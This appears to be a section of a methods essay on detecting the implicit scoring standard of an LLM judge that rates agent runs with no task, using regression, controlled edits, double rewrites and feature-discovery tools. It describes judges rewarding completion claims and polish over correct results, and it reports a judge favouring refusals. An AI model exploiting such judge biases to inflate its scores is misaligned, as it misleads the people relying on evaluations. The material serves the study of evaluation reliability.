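The copies would need the same training prompts and the same number of examples, so that a difference in their verdicts didn't come from one having trained longer. Each recipe should also be run several times from different random starting points. If verdicts differ as much between two copies with the same recipe as between two with different recipes, the recipe isn't causing the difference.

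All the copies could use the method from Li and colleagues, which compares the probabilities of "A" and "B", so that the untouched pretrained model could take part without first learning to write out a score. The prompt should mention neither a user nor an assistant, since either word would suggest a purpose. Each copy should also judge some runs with the task stated. If a recipe changes the verdicts equally with and without a stated task, it has changed the model's judgement in general, but if they change only when the task is missing, that would point to the default purpose.

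Repeating the experiment with a second pretrained model would show how much the starting point matters. The default would more likely come from post-training if copies trained with the same recipe agreed across both models, and probably from pretraining if copies of the same model agreed whatever their recipe. A mixture seems most likely, because the two reward models trained by Christian and colleagues converged partway and then stopped.

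Parts of this design already exist. Li and colleagues tested aligned versions of Llama 2 13B made with four recipes, including Meta's own and those of two community projects, Vicuna and Tulu. The published similarity of 0.89 is an average over these versions, but comparing each model's weights could show whether any recipe stood out. Yuan and colleagues held the base model fixed and varied the training examples. In both studies, the judges could see the request and assessed answers instead of agent runs, so someone would still have to collect verdicts on runs with no stated task.

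The experiment need not take much compute, because Christian and colleagues trained models of only two or three billion parameters by adjusting a small set of added weights. But models this small may not be suitable for judging long agent runs. If none of the copies can add up the cost register, a copy that has learned to score for accuracy will rate Run B as highly as one that has learned to score for polish. The researcher would first need to check that the model can find the wrong total when asked.

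## How to detect the default purpose from score patterns

A developer with a judge model and a few hundred no-task runs can learn a good deal about the judge's default purpose from its scores. The procedure is to score the runs again with each candidate purpose stated, edit runs one feature at a time, pair runs with unrelated tasks, and compare the judge's reasons with its scores. The numbers below for the budget folder are invented for illustration, while those attached to named papers are measurements.

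### Scoring the same runs under stated purposes

Suppose the developer has 200 runs from ten folders, including the budget folder. The no-task prompt should contain as little as possible, for example "Score this record from 0 to 10." Four other prompts each add one sentence:

- *User help:* score higher the more this work would help the person responsible for the files.
- *Completion:* score higher the more clearly the record shows a piece of work begun and finished.
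- *Conduct:* score higher the more carefully and economically the agent worked, whatever it produced.
- *Style:* score higher the better the text is written and presented.

The judge scores every run several times under all five prompts, each time in a fresh conversation so that a stated purpose can't carry over into the no-task scores. The developer then fits

S₀(τ) = a + Σ_g w_g · S_g(τ) + error

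where S₀ is the average no-task score for run τ, S_g is the average score under stated purpose g, w_g is that purpose's weight, and a allows for one prompt producing higher scores overall. This is the earlier weighted-purpose formula with the judge's own scores in place of the unknown values.

A judge might put Run B, the neat summary with the wrong total, first because it values completion, or because it values helpfulness but didn't check the sum. Using the judge's own scores helps to tell these cases apart. A judge that doesn't check sums will also score Run B too high for user help when the prompt states that purpose, so the fit can still attribute the no-task score to helpfulness. This depends on the judge being equally careless under both prompts, and mentioning a responsible person might be enough to make it check.

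The developer fits the weights on five folders and predicts the no-task scores in the other five. Holding out whole folders is a harder test than holding out random runs, because a formula that fits only the quirks of the budget folder will fail on the water quality folder. The table shows possible results for one imaginary judge.

| Predictor of the no-task scores | Variation explained in the held-out folders (invented) |
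|---|---|
| Word count | 31% |
| User help | 38% |
| Completion | 52% |
| All four purposes | 58% |
| Highest of the four scores for each run | 35% |

Completion predicts the scores better than any other single candidate here, and much better than word count. The last row shows a simple version of the inferred-purpose account, which scores each run on whatever it does best. This version predicts the imaginary judge's scores badly.

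Whether 58% is a good result depends on how noisy the scores are. If two sets of no-task scores for the same runs correlate at 0.75, even a perfect formula could explain only 75% of the variation in one set. The 17 percentage points between 58% and 75% would come from something the four purposes don't cover, or from a relationship that isn't a weighted sum.

Noise in the stated-purpose scores causes a different error. A purpose with noisy scores gets too little weight, and a purpose with steadier scores that correlate with them gets too much. Averaging repeated scores reduces this error, but correlated purposes remain hard to separate. A judge's scores on different criteria can rise and fall almost together, as they did in the study by Feuer and colleagues. If user help and completion were the only two purposes in the formula and correlated at 0.93, the uncertainty in each weight would be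 about 2.7 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. The developer needs plenty of runs that score differently on different purposes, like the four in the budget folder, and should pick them before seeing any no-task scores.

### Changing one thing in a run

A fitted weight is only a correlation, so to find out what causes a score, the developer can edit a run, score both versions without a task, and record the change in score. The table gives the change to expect under each purpose. Run A is the rough but correct note, C changes nothing and asks for an instruction, and D is the polished essay.

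| Edit | User help | Completion | Conduct | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: add "All work is complete" | No change | Up | No change or down | No change |
| Run B: delete the summary but keep the claim of completion | Down | Down, unless the claim is enough | Down | Down |
| Run B: correct the total | Up | No change | No change | No change |
| Run D: end by asking what the reader needs | No change or up | Down | Up | No change |
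| Run A: improve only the formatting | Slightly up | Slightly up | No change | Up |
| Run C, with every file read three times: delete the repeats | No change | No change | Up | No change, or down if length counts |

These predictions follow from the definitions of the four purposes. The developer should write the predictions down before scoring anything. Otherwise, they can make almost any change fit a favoured purpose afterwards.

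The effects of several edits have to be compared. If the score rises when Run A claims to be complete and barely falls when Run B loses its summary, the judge is rewarding the claim rather than the work, which would fit learned features better than a goal of completion. If formatting raises the score but correcting the total has no effect, style is the more likely explanation, though the judge may also have missed the correction. Scoring the corrected run under the stated user-help purpose would help show which explanation is right.

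The weights from the first part can also be used to predict the size of each change. Suppose the imaginary judge's weights are 0.10 for user help, 0.55 for completion, 0.15 for conduct and 0.20 for style. Under the stated purposes, better formatting raises Run A's style score by 4 points and its completion score by 1, and leaves the others unchanged. The no-task score should then rise by 0.55 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.35. A rise of 3 points would mean that formatting affects the no-task score more than the weights account for.

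Agent runs are harder to edit than chatbot answers because later steps refer to earlier ones. If the developer deletes Run B's summary file but leaves a later directory listing that includes it, the judge may lower the score because the record is inconsistent. The developer also has to edit every tool output that mentions the file.

A developer needs to test more than one edited run, because a judge may score the same run differently each time. If repeated scores for the same run have a standard deviation of 1 point, and an edit shifts every run's score by half a point, the developer needs about 63 pairs of original and edited runs for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

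### Correcting for the side effects of a rewrite

A program can insert a sentence, but turning a rough note into a neat one usually takes a language model, which may also change other things. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these side effects by rewriting each text twice.

In one example from Reber and colleagues, a reward model gives a score of −7.6 to a film review that begins with "It" and is full of typing errors. GPT-4o rewrites the review so that it no longer starts with a vowel, but it also fixes the typing errors, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrites the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stays at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typing errors, so the difference between their scores, zero, is a better estimate of the effect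 of the opening letter.

For a text y that already has the feature, the estimated effect is

effect = R(y″) − R(y′)

where R is the reward, y′ is a rewrite without the feature, and y″ is a rewrite of y′ that restores it. For a text that starts without the feature, y′ adds it, y″ removes it again, and the subtraction runs the other way. In the budget folder, a model would make Run A's note neat and then make the neat version rough again, and the developer would compare those two versions and ignore the original.

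The proof that this method works assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction and that they add to the score separately from the feature. A model that drops a proposal's name only when it rewrites a neat note as a rough one would break the first assumption, and the missing name's effect on the score would be counted as an effect of formatting. A judge that rewards clear wording more in a neat note than in a rough one would break the second. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient but don't claim that they always hold.

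The researchers tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, they took reviews that began with a vowel and added typing errors to a growing share of the words. The simple comparison of reviews and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite stayed close to zero. They also used a sentiment classifier as a reward model, since a review's length should hardly affect whether the classifier calls it positive. When they selected reviews so that long ones were more often positive, the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of length changed a lot, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

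On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons, because long answers in the test data also differ in other ways. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier evidence that judges favour long answers, at least where it comes from correlations. But the words GPT-4o adds to lengthen a film review may have little in common with the extra steps in an agent's run, so the developer still has to test length in runs directly.

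Rewriting short texts is cheap, at roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. Adding a feature can affect the score differently from removing it. Adding a completion claim to a run that lacked one might raise its score by a full point, while removing the claim from a run that had one might lower its score by only half a point because the finished file is still there. The developer should report the two effects separately.

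Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of responses that separate content quality from verbosity, and use them to train reward models. Such pairs would also work as a test of whether a judge rewards length. In one pair, both notes could report the same missing cost estimates, one in 50 words and the other in 200. In another, both notes could be 100 words long, with only one reporting the missing estimates.

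### Giving the judge an unrelated task

The developer can also show how much of the score depends on the run alone by giving the judge a task unrelated to the run. For the budget runs, this might be "Find the cheapest kettle and add it to the cart." All four runs fail at that task, so a judge that scores only success should give them about the same low score.

Suppose the scores for Runs A, B, C and D are 6, 8, 2 and 4 without a task, and 2, 3, 0 and 1 with the kettle task. The average has dropped from 5 to 1.5, so the judge has used the task. But the order is the same and every gap between runs has only halved, although the task should have made those differences irrelevant. The gaps alone, which Mao and colleagues measured for chat responses, would not show the drop in the average.

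If the runs keep their no-task order under the kettle task, the judge probably applies some of the same standard whether or not it has a task. If the order disappears, the no-task scores may have come from tasks that the judge inferred from the runs, which the kettle task then replaced. Scores near zero make these two cases hard to tell apart because they leave little room for differences between runs. Having the judge choose between pairs of runs, or score them from 0 to 100, would help.

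The judge might take an unrelated task for a mistake in the file and disregard it. The developer should therefore add a task that suits the folder but none of the runs, such as checking whether the timetable follows the budget rules. Using several tasks of each kind would show whether the result depends on the particular task chosen.

### Comparing reasons with weights

The last part of the procedure uses the judge's explanations, which the developer should collect separately, since having to write reasons could change the scores. A person or another model then sorts the reasons by purpose. For the imaginary judge, the comparison could look like this:

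| Purpose | Reasons that mention it (invented) | Fitted weight (invented) | Matching edit and change in score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User help | 55% | 0.10 | Total corrected: +0.1 |
| Completion | 15% | 0.55 | Completion claim added: +1.4 |
| Conduct | 20% | 0.15 | Repeated steps deleted: +0.3 |
| Style | 10% | 0.20 | Formatting improved: +1.3 |

This judge usually explains its scores by how much the run helped the user, but its weights and its responses to edits suggest that it rewards completion and style. When the three columns disagree, the edit column is the most trustworthy because only the edits change the run.

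Counting mentions is crude because a judge may bring up accuracy by habit. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, developed a way to separate such habits from real differences. A model compares two items, names the features on which they differ and picks the stronger item on each. The method then assumes that

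P(the model mentions feature k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ_k)

P(it picks the first item, if it mentions k) = σ(Δ + β)

Here Δ is the first item's score on the feature minus the second's, γ_k is how readily the model mentions the feature, and β is the model's bias toward whichever item comes first. The expression log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference, whichever item scores higher. If γ_k = −2, for instance, the model would mention a feature 21% of the time when two runs are equal on it and 73% when they differ by 3. So if the model doesn't mention accuracy, that is weak evidence that the two runs seem about equally accurate.

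Arnaudo and colleagues tested this method on 200 artificial cover letters for a real software job, with planted qualities such as years of experience and open-source work. The method recovered all the planted qualities it was meant to find, whereas a model that received the whole set at once missed some and merged others. It also flags features whose scores the comparisons don't determine. Arnaudo and colleagues also use it to audit a model's overall decisions, by breaking an overall score down into the features the model mentions. It therefore suits this comparison, but it can't reveal a factor that the judge never mentions.

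A researcher with access to the model's internals can look for information that the score doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 64 open-weight judges and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on their internal activations. On deliberately misleading comparisons, the probe agreed with people more often than the judges' own verdicts did. A probe might similarly find that a judge's activations contain information about Run B's wrong total, even when the judge ranks that run first. The paper doesn't settle whether a judge uses the information a probe recovers, so the researcher would still need to correct the total and rescore the run.

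### Finding a purpose that nobody listed

The four purposes left 17 percentage points unexplained for the imaginary judge. The judge might also be rewarding something else, such as caution or originality. The developer could take the runs whose scores the formula predicts worst, have the judge compare them in pairs, and use an automated tool to look for what the winning runs have in common.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe a tool that reverses Constitutional AI by working back from preferences to written principles:

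1. A language model reads one pair of texts and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and decides which text the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
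5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

The resulting list is a constitution. Findeis and colleagues test it by having a model use it to judge the pairs and measuring how often the model reproduces the original choices. In a trial with planted preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, the constitutions clearly improved agreement and often closely matched the planted rules. Leaving out the testing and filtering steps lowered performance more than any other change they tried.

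Findeis and colleagues point out that a constitution is hard to test when the model already agrees with the choices without one. Applying the tool to a judge's default purpose is the extreme case, because the judge could reproduce most of its own no-task verdicts with an empty constitution.

Reversing the verdicts is one way to avoid this problem. Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, and generated constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs. On unseen pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one. When the constitutions were generated from 324 pairs, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the test requires a model that can follow rules it would normally go against. If a constitution generated from a judge's reversed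 verdicts raised agreement by a similar amount, its principles would have to contain information about those verdicts.

Even then, several constitutions may fit the choices equally well, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge, and the judge may not have used any of them. The developer can test the principles the tool finds with the edits from the second part of the procedure. If the tool returns "select the run that changes fewer files", the developer can add or remove a harmless file change and check whether the judge's choice changes.

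Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, start from features instead of rules. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input using only a few of its available features, then finds recurring patterns in the differences. Theirs has 32 features, with about four active for each pair. A language model reads five strong examples of a feature and writes a description, such as "uses emojis", and another model checks the description on 300 further pairs. Finally, the researchers fit

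P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

where z_j is the strength of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, β_j and γ are their weights, and α is a constant. Including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because it is common in long answers.

Across seven datasets of preferences, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched 60.4% of the reasons people wrote for their choices, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. A developer who checks a judge's reasons against fitted features needs a similar baseline, because a vague reason matches almost anything.

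Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the method to three judge models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 27,734 pairs of chatbot responses. All three tended to prefer concrete structures and measurable processes to flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to have the opposite preference. Claude favoured refusals, and responses that mention an AI's limits, more than people did. A preference for admitting limits might raise Run C's score, and it doesn't quite match any of the four candidate purposes.

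Sparse autoencoders trained only on differences between responses produced 18 features with reliable descriptions, which predicted the three judges' verdicts with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Methods that also learned from the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their 32 features had reliable descriptions. The 18 features therefore achieved only about a third to a half of the best methods' improvement over guessing. Some of this gap may be because only the better predictors received the prompt.

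Both studies removed prompts that needed an objectively correct answer, so their results show little about how judges treat mistakes. An embedding of Run B might capture its neat summary of costs but is unlikely to capture the error in the total. Long runs might also need summarising before embedding, and a summary could leave out whatever the judge was rewarding.

### How the test runs affect the answer

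An audit can find only the preferences that its test runs allow a judge to express. Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters show. In two of their datasets, people received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with diverse values, and these differed mainly in content. An audit based on PRISM could therefore detect preferences about refusals, whereas one based on Community Alignment would have little evidence of them.

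Runs without a task pose a similar problem. Most of the open-ended runs that Kozachek and Srivastava collected ended without a file. A developer with a random sample of them would have little finished work to compare, and might conclude that completion hardly matters to the judge. Adding runs like B and D would fix this, but the weights would then describe a deliberately chosen mixture rather than the runs the judge normally scores.

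Correlations in the test set can also change the result even when the judge stays the same. Reber and colleagues varied how often the complex answers in HelpSteer were also the helpful ones. The simple comparison's estimate for the same reward model changed with that mixture, while the double rewrite's estimate remained stable. If every neat summary in the developer's runs has a correct total, a judge that rewards neatness will also seem to reward accuracy. If the accurate runs are also the rough ones, a judge that rewards accuracy can seem indifferent to it.

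A pattern in people's choices can reverse from one dataset to another. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of preferring neutrality over information, on pairs where it applied, matched 58.0% of choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues found that jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and less likely to win in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Different people made these choices, so the texts don't explain all of the differences.

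A strong effect can also be mislabelled. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment seems an unlikely cause. After looking at the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. In a budget folder, a judge might mark down Run D for being off topic, and an automated description could wrongly attribute the low score to a dislike of civic participation.

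Wedgwood and colleagues report that judges agreed with people about 70% of the time on their main dataset, but GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes on legal and academic questions from Reddit only about 30% of the time. Two unrelated sets of choices would agree about half the time, so either the judge systematically chose what Reddit users rejected or some labels were reversed. Checking a few dozen pairs by hand would show which, and the same check is worth making before interpreting the weights of a no-task judge.

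### Position and prompt wording

When the judge compares two runs, their order can decide a close case. In the formula from Arnaudo and colleagues, suppose Run B is ahead of Run A by Δ = 0.3 on some feature and the preference for the first position is β = 0.5. The judge picks B 69% of the time when B comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds of picking B recovers the 0.3 difference. A developer who used only one order would think the judge clearly preferred whichever run came first.

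Writing a prompt that doesn't hint at a purpose is harder. "Agent" suggests someone acting for another person, "response" suggests a question, and "performance" suggests a task. Even "Score this record" might lead a judge to assess how well the agent kept its records. The contents of a run can also hint at a purpose, since the judge in the BabyAI experiment often assumed a mission without seeing one.

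The developer can repeat the first part of the procedure with several wordings of the judge's prompt, including one that states that the agent had no assigned task. If completion has a weight of about 0.5 under every wording, that weight probably reflects the judge rather than the prompt. If the weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, it depends on the wording, and any claim about a default purpose would need to specify the prompt.

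Requiring a score from 0 to 10 also makes the judge rank runs that it might otherwise decline to rank. The developer should include a version of the no-task prompt that lets the judge answer that it can't score the run without knowing the task. If it gives that answer for 180 of the 200 runs, the weights fitted to its forced scores could still predict new forced scores, which would matter to anyone whose software accepts only numbers. But those weights would describe a standard that the judge applies only when it has to give a score.
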